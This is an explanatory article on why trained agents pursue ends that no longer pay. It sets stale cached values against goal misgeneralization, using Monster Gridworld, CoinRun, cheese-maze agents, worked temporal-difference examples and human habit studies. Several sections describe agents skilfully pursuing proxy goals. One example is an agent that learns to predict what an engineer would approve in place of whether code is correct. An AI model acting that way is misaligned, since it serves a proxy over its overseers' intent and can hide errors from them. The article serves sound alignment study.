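# Outdated Value or Misgeneralized Goal: Finding Out Why an Agent Pursues an End That No Longer Pays

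## What are the two explanations for an agent chasing something that no longer pays?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and learns through training which actions to choose. A trained agent sometimes keeps pursuing an object or outcome that no longer earns any reward. This behavior has two main explanations. The agent may hold a stale value, which is an estimate of the object's worth that was correct when the agent learned it but wasn't updated when the world or the reward changed. Or training may have given the agent a goal that was wrong for some situations from the start, which went unnoticed because those situations rarely came up during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The two can look alike from outside, but they involve different histories, and a repair that suits one may do little for the other.

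### Reward, value and policy

Most work on the question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. Many tasks are divided into episodes. Each episode runs to an end point, and then a new one starts from a fresh position.

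A single reward matters less than the sum of rewards still to come, which researchers call the return. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) defines the return from time *t* as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step *t*, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86; after 17 steps it counts for 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters. The value of a situation is the average return the agent can expect from it, given how the agent acts.

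A situation with no reward of its own therefore has a high value if rewards regularly follow it. In the simplest form of the distinction between ends and means, an end is rewarded directly, while a means earns no reward itself and is worth having only for what it leads to. A thing's purpose is what made it worth pursuing during training, such as the reward it led to. An agent can keep pursuing a means after its purpose has gone, and the means then looks like an end from outside.

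An agent's policy turns observations into actions. Some agents also have a critic, which estimates future reward. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning* that in these actor-critic methods, the learned value guides the improvement of the policy. Once training ends, the policy can usually run without the critic. A mistaken or outdated valuation may then survive only as a tendency to act in a certain way, with no explicit number for an engineer to look up.

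Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, distinguish two ways an agent can value its actions, using the example of a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food magazine to collect a pellet. A model-based controller holds a small map of the task (pressing delivers food, entering the magazine obtains it) and calculates the value of pressing by following the map to its end. A model-free controller stores only a number for each action in each situation, such as a high one for pressing the lever at the start and a low one for entering the magazine before any food is there. Daw and colleagues call this storage "caching", and a cached value is a stored estimate used without fresh calculation. Caching saves the time and memory needed to look ahead through a long chain of consequences, and avoids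 the errors that doing so invites. But the stored number doesn't record that pressing leads to a pellet. If the pellet becomes worthless, the number stays the same until new experience changes it, for example through temporal-difference learning, which shifts each estimate towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next situation.

No agent meets every possible situation in training. The situations it does meet make up its training distribution. Outside that distribution, its behaviour depends on how it generalises, and training could not have corrected that behaviour.

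### Monster Gridworld

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a small game in which a means to an end stops being useful. In Monster Gridworld, the agent moves on a 14-by-14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple gives a reward of +1. The monsters chase the agent, and a collision gives −1 if the agent has no shield. If it has one, the collision gives 0, the monster disappears and the agent loses the shield. Picking up a shield gives no reward. The agent can carry up to ten shields, and it cannot simply run away, because each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice on every turn.

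The agent observes the whole board and the number of shields it is carrying. In a sample run from Shah and colleagues, an unshielded agent loses four points to monsters within three steps. It picks up a shield on the last of those steps, and on the next step the shield destroys a monster without the agent losing any points. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that a shield will prevent one collision ten steps from now. The shield then saves 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, nearly as much as an apple within reach is worth. On a board without monsters, the same shield saves nothing. The best policy is therefore to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

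Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each length, they trained ten copies with different random starting points for at least three billion steps each, by which time performance had levelled off. They discarded the best and worst copies and ran each of the remaining eight through 100 test episodes.

Monsters are nearly always on the board during the first 25 steps of an episode, so the 25-step agent trained almost entirely in conditions where shields were useful. In the longer test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, which left it in a situation that was rare in its training. It then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Over the whole test, it gathered more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agent. The 100-step agent, whose training did include boards without monsters, behaved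 almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. Any agent crossing the board will step on some shields by accident, so only the shields that the 25-step agent collected above that rate need explaining.

Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fit the short training episodes, from preferring shields only while monsters are present, as intended, to always preferring them. The 25-step agent landed in between. In videos on the paper's companion web page, also titled *Goal Misgeneralization*, this agent doesn't switch completely to apples after the last monster has gone, while the 100-step agent switches almost exclusively to them. The page labels these videos as cherry-picked, so the averages over many episodes are better evidence.

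Shah and colleagues classify the case as goal misgeneralization, and the design of the game supports them. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent was rewarded for every apple and never for a shield. The rule was also the same in training and in the test, so a correct valuation could not have gone out of date. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a short public account of the work, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress that the agent's capabilities carry over to the new situation while the intended goal does not. The 25-step agent fits this description because it still moved about the board capably after the monsters had gone, rather than at random, but collected the wrong things.

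The comparison between the 25-step and 100-step agents does not perfectly isolate the effect of the missing boards, because episode length also determines how far ahead rewards can fall within an episode. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. Monster Gridworld shows that the failure can happen, but it gives little indication of how often it happens in systems that weren't designed to produce it.

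### A hypothetical version with harmless monsters

In a hypothetical version of the game, which Shah and colleagues do not report testing, an agent trains on 200-step episodes under the original rules. It learns the intended behaviour of collecting shields while there are monsters, then apples once the monsters are gone. The designers then change one rule, so that a collision without a shield gives 0 instead of −1. The monsters look and move the same as before, and still disappear when they run into a shielded agent. The designers do not train the agent any further.

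Shields no longer prevent any loss, so the best policy is now simpler: go straight for the apples. But the observation includes only the board and the number of shields, and neither looks different. Without further training, the agent's policy therefore selects the same actions as before. While monsters are in sight, the agent still collects shields when it could be collecting apples. In the illustration above, where a shield was worth 0.90 under the old rule, the agent acts as though that were still true, although a shield is now worth zero.

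This agent has a stale value. Its valuation of shields on boards with monsters was right under the reward rule that held while it was learning. The rule has since changed, so the same action after the same observation now leads to a different reward. The 25-step agent in the original game was still under the same reward rule as in training, but it faced a kind of board that training had hardly covered.

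| | Original game, 25-step agent | Hypothetical game, harmless monsters |
|---|---|---|
| Board on which the surplus appears | No monsters left | Monsters still visible |
| Reward rule since training | Unchanged | Collisions no longer cost anything |
| Was a high value for shields ever right on such a board? | No | Yes, before the rule changed |
| Source of the surplus | A preference that training did not confine to boards with monsters | A correct preference that nothing has updated |

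The explanations differ most clearly in the third row. If the surplus results from a stale value, the agent was once right to value shields highly in situations like the present one, but the payoff then changed and the valuation didn't follow. If it results from goal misgeneralization, the agent was never right to value shields highly in such situations. Training rewarded it for pursuing shields in other situations and gave it too little reason to pursue them only there, so the tendency was already wrong for the present situation when training ended.

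### What watching the agent cannot reveal

Someone who saw only the totals for each episode, many shields and few apples, could not tell the two games apart. Watching the board as well would not settle the question. For the agents in the table, we can attribute a surplus of shields among visible monsters to a stale value, and a surplus on an empty board to goal misgeneralization, but only because we already know the agents' histories.

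When an agent collects useless shields on a board full of harmless monsters, the obvious explanation is a stale value, learned when collisions still lost the agent a point. Goal misgeneralization could produce the same behavior. Suppose the agent trained on boards where the monsters were always harmless and an apple always lay on the square next to a shield. Heading for shields was then a good way to find apples, so shields were a proxy, something that goes together with reward in training but may not do so later. If the apples now lie elsewhere, the agent may keep heading for the shields even though the reward rule has never changed.

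An agent that hoards shields on an empty board could also be acting on an outdated value. It might have trained under a rule that gave +1 reward for every shield, which the designers later removed without changing the agent. These histories are thought experiments, but they show that the surplus alone is compatible with both explanations. Watching the agent for longer would give a better estimate of how many shields it collects, but would not reveal how shields used to be rewarded.

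Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied a related problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They asked how far an agent's past choices determine its choices in a changed environment, assuming that the agent picks whatever its internal model of the world ranks best. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments to maximise an average outcome that also depends on blood pressure. They give two possible internal models that agree exactly on everything an observer could record in the original environment. Then a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. Under one model, treatment 1 now succeeds with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with 0.2. Under the other, treatment 0 succeeds with probability 0.8 and treatment 1 with 0.4. The system's choice will depend on which model it has, and an observer cannot tell which from the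 earlier records.

Behaviour can still be informative. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds that in some cases rule out certain decisions, and these bounds tend to be more useful when the changed condition was already common in the original data. This fits the 25-step agent, which rarely saw a board without monsters during training, so its behaviour in training is weak evidence of whether it prefers shields always or only under threat. The theorem is about predicting future choices, though, and diagnosing the cause of a past choice is a further problem. The two candidate systems in the medical example also share an objective and differ only in their models of the world, whereas with a shield-collecting agent the objective is in doubt too.

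*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) treats beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows two can often infer the third. When only the actions are known, many combinations of belief and desire fit. The shield collector might want to avoid losses and have an outdated estimate of what monsters do, or it might want shields for their own sake, in which case nothing about it is outdated. A cached value combines belief and desire in a single number, which reflects both what will happen and how much it is worth.

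Training records can show whether the reward rule ever changed, but they do not always settle the question. The 25-step agent's training was compatible with a spectrum of goals, and a complete log would not have shown in advance where on that spectrum the agent would end up. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in unseen environments from its training history. An observer can learn more by intervening than by only watching. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer may design the environments in which the agent acts. This result depends on strong assumptions, among them that the agent maximises its objective optimally and generalises perfectly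 to new environments. The 25-step agent is unlikely to meet the second assumption.

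## How does a value that was once right become outdated?

Someone who has recently moved house may set off home deep in thought and turn towards the old address. Drummond and Niv (2024) use this wrong turn as an example of a habit, and note that actions become habitual because they have reliably led to good outcomes. Habits also respond to circumstances, so a person walking home out of habit still turns left at the correct junction. The turn towards the old address was correct for years, but the tendency to make it didn't change when the person moved.

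A stale value in an artificial agent has the same history. The way an agent learns a stored value helps explain why the correction can come late or never.

### The temporal-difference update

The standard rule for learning cached values is the temporal-difference update:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the stored estimate for situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows it. As before, r is the reward and γ the discount factor. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. One update runs as follows:

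1. The agent leaves situation s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′.
2. It looks up its estimate for s′, multiplies it by γ and adds r. The sum is a fresh estimate of what s was worth, based partly on what has just happened.
3. It subtracts the old estimate for s. The difference is the prediction error, which is negative if things turned out worse than expected.
4. It moves the old estimate by a fraction α of that error.

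With α = 1, the agent would overwrite its estimate on every visit, so a single unlucky visit could erase everything it had learned. A small α averages over many visits, which protects the estimate from chance but also makes the agent slow to react when a change is real.

The update changes only the estimate for s. It uses the current estimate for s′, whether or not that estimate is still correct.

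### An emptied chest

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One path leads to a key and then to the chest it opens, and the other leads to an option worth 5. Picking up the key earns no reward, but opening the chest earns 10 and ends the trip. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the key is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent has made the trip often enough to learn both values, 10 for the chest and 9 for the key. It always picks the option with the higher estimate, so it goes for the key. Its learning rate is 0.1.

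Someone then empties the chest without changing how it looks. The key is now worth nothing, and the agent should switch to the rival option.

On the next trip, the agent picks up the key, walks to the chest and updates the key's value before opening the chest. Picking up the key gave a reward of 0 and the stored estimate for the chest is still 10, so the new estimate for the key is 0.9 × 10 = 9. This equals the old estimate, so the key's value doesn't change. The agent then opens the chest, finds nothing and lowers the chest's value from 10 to 9. On the trip after that, the new estimate for the key is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which gives a prediction error of −0.9. The key's value falls by a tenth of that, to 8.91.

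The chest loses a tenth of its remaining value on every trip, so after n trips its value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. Writing K_n for the key's value after n trips, the update gives

K_n = 0.9 K_{n−1} + 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.9 K_{n−1} + 0.9ⁿ

Starting from K_0 = 9, this works out as K_n = 0.9ⁿ(9 + n).

| Trips since the chest was full | Chest's value | Key's value | Key's value if the agent had first learned separately that the chest is worth 0 |
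|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
| 2 | 8.10 | 8.91 | 7.29 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 8.27 | 5.31 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 7.97 | 4.78 (agent switches) |
| 10 | 3.49 | 6.62 | |
| 14 | 2.29 | 5.26 | |
| 15 | 2.06 | 4.94 (agent switches) | |

After 14 trips, the agent still values the key slightly more than the rival option, so it goes once more. The fifteenth trip brings the key's value below 5, and the agent switches. By then it has passed up the rival option 15 times, forgoing a total reward of 75. If the agent updated the chest before the key on each trip, it would switch only one trip earlier.

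The last column of the table describes an agent that learns about the chest separately. Before it returns to the fork, someone repeatedly places it in front of the open, empty chest until its estimate for the chest drops to 0. The agent still values the key at 9, because none of those visits started with the key, so it sets off to fetch the key even though it already values the chest at 0. The fresh estimate for the key is 0 on every trip, so the key's value after n trips is 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5 after trip 6.

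A planner, by contrast, stores the facts that the key opens the chest and that the chest is empty, and it calculates the key's value from them when it reaches the fork. This value is 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the planner takes the rival option on its first visit after learning that the chest is empty.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman note in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that a planner of this kind only has to correct the part of its model that has changed. But until it learns that the chest is empty, it will calculate a value of 9 from its outdated model and go for the key like the other agent.

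People seem to use both caching and planning, so an outdated cached value may affect their choices only some of the time. In experiments that Kool and colleagues review, people who had to hold numbers in memory while choosing relied heavily on model-free control and showed almost no sign of planning. In another experiment, people planned more on trials where the rewards were five times as large, but only in a version of the task where planning earned more. A person who fetches the key when distracted may therefore leave it alone when the stakes are high, even though its cached value has not changed.

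### How an update can fail to arrive

The agent at the fork eventually corrects itself because it keeps learning, keeps visiting the chest and receives an accurate reward signal every time. If any of these conditions fails, the outdated value can last much longer.

In the simplest case, engineers switch off an agent's learning after training. This in effect sets α to 0, so the key's value stays at 9 however many times the agent finds the chest empty. This happened in the hypothetical game with harmless monsters.

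An agent that is still learning may keep an outdated value because it stops trying the option that would correct it. After 15 trips, the agent at the fork abandons the key with a stored value of 4.94, although the key is worth 0. If the rival option later drops to 4, the agent goes back to the key and needs four more fruitless trips before it gives up again. The agent can also undervalue the key. If someone refills the chest after the agent has left, the key is worth 9 again, but the agent still values it at 4.94 and keeps taking the rival option, which is worth 5. It will find out only if it occasionally tries an option that it believes is worse.

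The agent may also learn slowly. It would abandon the key after 3 trips at a learning rate of 0.5, but only after 151 at a rate of 0.01. A low rate slows learning when outcomes are better than expected, too. If an agent starts with values of 0 for both the key and the chest, and someone repeatedly leads it to a full chest, it needs 19 trips at a rate of 0.1 before it values the key above 5. The 15 trips it takes to unlearn the preference are therefore no sign of a special attachment to the key, since the same low rate made the agent slow to want it.

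Learning about a late step may not change an agent's estimates for earlier steps. The agent that learned about the chest separately has this problem. Kool and colleagues explain that temporal-difference learning needs unbroken paths through the task, since each estimate draws on the one directly after it. Longer chains increase the delay. Suppose the agent needs a map to find the key, and must now choose between fetching the map and the rival option worth 5. The map's value starts at 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. After someone empties the chest, that value doesn't change until the third trip, and it stays above 5 until trip 23. An algorithm that waited until the end of each trip and updated every step from the total reward would avoid this delay. In the original example, it would abandon the key after 6 trips instead of 15.

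An experiment reviewed by Kool and colleagues tested whether people have the same difficulty. Participants first learned the layout of a small task, and then learned that action A was better than action B at the starting point. Next, without returning to the start, they learned that the place A led to was worse than the place B led to. Temporal-difference learning alone predicts that they would still prefer A when they returned to the start, but many choices shifted towards B, and a short rest before the final test made the shift larger. Kool and colleagues attribute this to replay, in which the brain simulates the missing connections and learns from them as if they were real. People can thus update the value of an earlier action without repeating the whole sequence, which a plain temporal-difference learner cannot do.

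Finally, the change may never show up in anything the agent can perceive. The agent at the fork cannot see that the chest is empty, but it receives a reward of 0 when it opens it. Suppose instead that someone replaces the gold with counterfeit coins, and the mechanism that calculates the agent's reward counts them as real. The reward stays at 10 and the prediction error stays at 0, so the agent can make a thousand trips with learning switched on and still value the key at 9. If the people running the agent wanted it to collect real gold, its trips no longer serve their purpose.

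These failures can also occur together. A slow learner is more likely to face a new change before it has adjusted to the last one, and an agent that stops visiting a place after a partial correction may keep the remaining error for a long time. A single remaining error of 4.94 isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

### What an agent may have cached

In the example so far, the agent stores one number for the key and another for the chest. Other agents store other kinds of values, and the kind affects which mistakes they make.

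An agent may cache the value of an action in a particular situation, such as picking up the key at the fork. The rat in the example from Daw and colleagues stores a value for pressing the lever in the same way. If the stored value goes out of date, the agent repeats the particular action that used to be rewarded. If someone moves the key, the stored value doesn't help the agent find it.

It may also cache the value of a state, meaning a whole situation, such as standing in front of the chest or having a strong position in a game. Princeton Insights' *The false duality of habitual versus goal-directed behavior* gives the example of chess players, who cannot foresee every line of play and so rely on learned values for certain configurations, such as control of the centre of the board. A player can calculate a few moves ahead and then use such a value to judge the resulting position.

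Kool and colleagues call this combination "planning-until-habit". The agent looks ahead a limited number of steps, adds up the rewards it expects along the way, and then adds a cached value for the point where it stops. If it looks no steps ahead, it acts purely from habit, and if it looks ahead without limit, it is a pure planner. Keramati and colleagues (2016), whose work the chapter reviews, tested the idea with a three-step task. Participants appeared to plan as far as the second step and use cached values for the third. Under time pressure, they used cached values for the second step too.

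In the chest example, an agent that plans one step ahead predicts that the key leads to the chest, but uses a stored value for the chest. Its value for the key is always 0.9 times its current value for the chest. After someone empties the chest, this agent needs 6 ordinary trips before it prefers the rival option, compared with 15 for the agent that caches everything. It still switches later than the full planner. Planning one step ahead removes the delay between updating the chest's value and updating the key's, but the agent still has to correct its outdated value for the chest through experience.

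An agent can also cache the value of an outcome, such as how much a gold coin is worth wherever it finds one. If the coins lose their worth, every plan that ends in coins goes wrong at once, even if the agent knows exactly where they are. A devaluation test changes a value at this level, for instance by making a food worthless to an animal, and then checks whether the animal still works for it.

Lastly, an agent may cache the value of adopting a goal. Kool and colleagues note that a planner can work out how to reach a goal once it has one, but a person could adopt too many goals at any moment to evaluate them all. One solution is to store, for each kind of situation, how rewarding different goals have been in the past. The agent then picks a goal by its stored value and plans how to reach it.

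Their example is a journalist whose days follow a regular series of goals: find out what has happened, consult the editor, get interviews, write a draft. Getting interviews was a valuable goal yesterday and probably will be today, so the journalist doesn't need to reconsider it each morning. But the journalist does need to plan every day how to get them, since reaching a president takes quite different steps from reaching a political dissident. This works well as long as interviews remain worth getting.

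### Goals chosen by habit

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, looked for this arrangement in people. The difficulty was showing that reward had strengthened a goal, rather than just strengthening an action or leading the participant to make a better plan.

They used several versions of a two-stage task, one of which Kool and colleagues describe in detail. In that version, participants chose between two of four possible actions on each trial. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one, so a participant who chose action 1 was presumably aiming for blue. Occasionally, the participant ended up in a green state instead. This was equally likely after every action, so reaching green gave no information about whether the choice had been good.

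On the critical trials, a participant chose action 1, landed in green and received a reward there. Cushman and Morris then checked whether this made the participant more likely to later choose action 3, which usually led to the same destination as action 1.

Neither of the simpler explanations predicts such an effect. A learner that caches the values of single actions would credit action 1, which it had just taken, and would not change the value of action 3. A planner would raise its estimate of green's value by some amount x. If every action leads to green with the same probability p, the value of each action then rises by px, so the planner has no new reason to prefer action 3 to an action that leads to red. If the reward makes action 3 more attractive than the alternatives, the credit must have gone to something that actions 1 and 3 share, which is the goal of reaching blue.

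Participants showed this effect across several experiments. After aiming for blue and receiving an unrelated reward in green, they became more inclined to aim for blue, including by an action they had not just taken. Cushman and Morris conclude that people can select goals by habit and then plan how to achieve them. They argue that this saves effort, since everyday tasks are too complex to plan exhaustively.

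The experiment studied how people assign credit, and it shows that a goal can gain value from a reward that reaching the goal did not produce. By extension, a goal's stored value could also stay high after the goal stops leading to reward, for any of the reasons that keep the key's value high. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it did not give participants a goal that led to reward at first and later stopped doing so.

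In *Habits of thought*, Morris (2022) reports that people keep setting a goal they were once rewarded for, even when they know that those rewards are irrelevant to the present context. He found similar persistence in which options people thought of when making a decision. But he found no such habit when people chose between ready-made sequences of actions, such as a series of button presses they had learned to treat as a unit. They chose these by planning alone. An agent that caches values at one level therefore may not cache them at another.

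*Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which the instructions changed the goal from trial to trial. Participants learned how likely each of two key presses was to produce a gold circle and a black circle. On some trials, a gold circle earned a point and black ones had no effect, while on others a black circle cost a point and gold ones had no effect. Participants could always see the current rule, so they didn't have to discover the change by trial and error. Their choices showed signs of planning, model-free learning and perseveration, as they tended to stick to the goal of avoiding punishment. Perseveration alone does not prove that a goal has a cached value, though, because a person might repeat a recent goal without having stored an estimate of its worth. Cushman and Morris's design is stronger on this point because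 the reward on the previous trial changed what people did next.

Another experiment found that the effects of rewarding a goal can last without making people inflexible. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, showed 86 participants a field of coloured, moving shapes. A cue on each trial told them whether to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of motion. For each participant, a correct answer had an 85% chance of earning a reward under one of these three rules and a 15% chance under the other two. After six blocks of 96 trials and a six-minute break, the participants did two more blocks, which they had been told would carry no rewards.

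In these final blocks, participants still did better with the formerly rewarded rule than with the others. Their odds of a correct answer were about 15% higher, and their responses were 1.73% faster. Ballard and colleagues considered whether participants had just become better at seeing the rewarded feature, but found no difference between the rules in how performance improved with practice. They also compared performance on an unrewarded rule when it alternated with the formerly rewarded one and when it alternated with the other unrewarded rule. If the formerly rewarded rule had become a rigid habit, it should have interfered in the first case, but they found no reliable sign that it did.

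This result limits what anyone can conclude about outdated goals, but it does not contradict Cushman and Morris. In the experiment by Ballard and colleagues, a cue always told participants which rule to follow, so they never had to choose a goal for themselves. They also gave up nothing by keeping their advantage at one rule, since it did not stop them from following another. An agent choosing between two paths has to give something up to pursue an outdated goal, and the experiment did not test that situation.

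### Flexible plans for an outdated end

An agent that has only cached the values of actions tends to behave rigidly when those values become outdated, like a person who walks to their old address out of habit. But if an agent plans its route and only the destination's value is stored, it can adapt its route even when that value is outdated.

Suppose that such an agent has an accurate map of the paths to the chest and a stored value of 10 for the chest itself. Someone has emptied the chest, but the agent's learning is switched off, so the stored value stays at 10. If a rockfall now blocks the usual path, the agent uses its map to find a detour. With γ = 0.9, it values the chest at 10 × 0.9⁶, or 5.31, from six steps away. It will therefore take a detour of up to six steps to the empty chest rather than accept a rival option worth 5. At seven steps, the chest's discounted value is 4.78, and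 the agent chooses the rival option.

This behaviour looks purposeful because the agent adapts to obstacles, weighs the length of the journey against the alternative, and abandons the chest when the journey becomes too long. But it bases all of these calculations on a value that is no longer right. An observer who blocked the path and watched the agent find another would learn that it can plan, but not whether the end is still worth pursuing or why the agent values it.

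Goal misgeneralization involves the same competence, so an agent's skill in reaching a useless end does not favour that explanation over a stale value.

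## How can training leave a goal detached from its purpose?

Goal misgeneralization can arise even when every reward in training is correct, because the same rewards are often compatible with several goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one of them, an agent learned to find cheese in mazes whose walls varied, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the agent went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese.

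### Goals that earn the same reward

The mouse could have learned to seek the cheese or to seek the corner. In every training maze, a route to one was also a route to the other, so both goals earned the same reward. Even with more mazes of the same kind, the rewards would have given the agent no reason to prefer either goal. This problem, in which the training data fit more than one solution, is called underdetermination or underspecification.

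Shah and colleagues describe the general case. A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Two settings of the parameters may both score well in training yet produce different behaviour in a new situation. Which one training reaches depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to reach some solutions more readily than others.

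Some ambiguities are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, would leave the best course of action the same in every maze, so it makes no difference which version of the reward an agent has learned. The ambiguity between cheese and corner matters because the two goals require different routes in some mazes. An agent that meets no such maze in training can learn either goal.

Langosco and colleagues suggest two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise a sequence of moves and fail when anything changes. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but diverges from it later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on inductive biases. The researchers expect agents to favour proxies that involve simpler features than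 the intended goal, or that the agent achieves more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, treat the problem formally. They start with the training objective U, which scores what the agent does, an alternative objective Ũ, and a set S of conditions available for training. Their argument uses two definitions:

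- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, under every condition in S, the two objectives have the same set of optimal policies.
- Ũ diverges substantially from U if there is some condition under which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly on U.

Suppose that a training method may produce any agent that acts optimally for a goal U throughout the training situations S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially different goal Ũ, an agent pursuing Ũ also acts optimally for U throughout S, so the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ under new conditions.

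One of their examples is an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the agent might learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two predictions differ when the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. More labels for code that the engineer can judge correctly would not distinguish between them.

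The result establishes that this is possible, but not how likely it is. It applies to a training method that does not favour any agent over another that does equally well in training, whereas real methods have inductive biases, which might favour the intended goal. It also requires the two objectives to have exactly the same optimal policies during training. Monster Gridworld does not meet this condition, because its short episodes contained some information that could distinguish the goals.

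### What counts as goal misgeneralization

An agent that fails in a new situation may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, or it may not be pursuing any goal. Shah and colleagues show both failures in an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know in advance. During training, a partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, which is an example of goal misgeneralization. It skilfully avoided obstacles while collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe its rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. The agent did worse by following the wrong partner than by getting stuck, since an agent that did nothing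 or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two requirements. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a policy with no particular goal. To test the second requirement, they take a trajectory τ, which is a record of the situations the agent passed through and the actions it took, and calculate its probability in two ways:

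p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first line, the agent mixture, takes the probability that something pursuing a reward function R would produce the trajectory, and weights it by R's prior probability, η_agt(R), for each possible R. The second line, the device mixture, does the same for policies d that need not serve any goal. If p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over the agent's trajectories, and the reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. The calculation also indicates which goals best fit the behaviour.

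The researchers tried this definition on a small grid where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. The table gives negative log-probabilities, so a lower number means the behaviour is more probable under the mixture.

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
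| Gets stuck after the starting point has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly separates the agent that goes to the wrong place from the one that gets stuck, but it is hard to use on anything much larger. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose sensible starting probabilities for all possible goals, and that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in complex environments. In their larger experiments, they instead looked for a plausible proxy that would explain the agent's behavior.

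Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with teaching it from scratch. Tuning might mean a better prompt or a little more training. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it is capable of pursuing the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with a different one. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally. Shah and colleagues describe their account of capability as provisional.

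An agent can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose a mouse always heads for the corner and cannot recognise cheese anywhere else, and teaching it to recognise cheese elsewhere would take as long as training a new agent. The mouse moves purposefully but earns little reward, so it meets the definition from Langosco and colleagues. Under the definition from Shah and colleagues, it has a capability problem, because nobody could quickly tune it to find the cheese.

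### Coins, gems and surplus keys

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall, and the agents learned to finish the levels reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

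The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the end. Other agents, trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels, missed it far less often in the test, and higher proportions helped more.

Even the agents that had never seen a coin elsewhere were not entirely indifferent to it. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often the agents would miss the coin if it were invisible. The agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that. "Move right" therefore describes most of their behaviour, but probably not all of it.

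In the cheese maze, the researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large. An imperfect proxy can evidently persist despite some contrary evidence, since these agents had seen during training that the cheese was not always in the exact corner.

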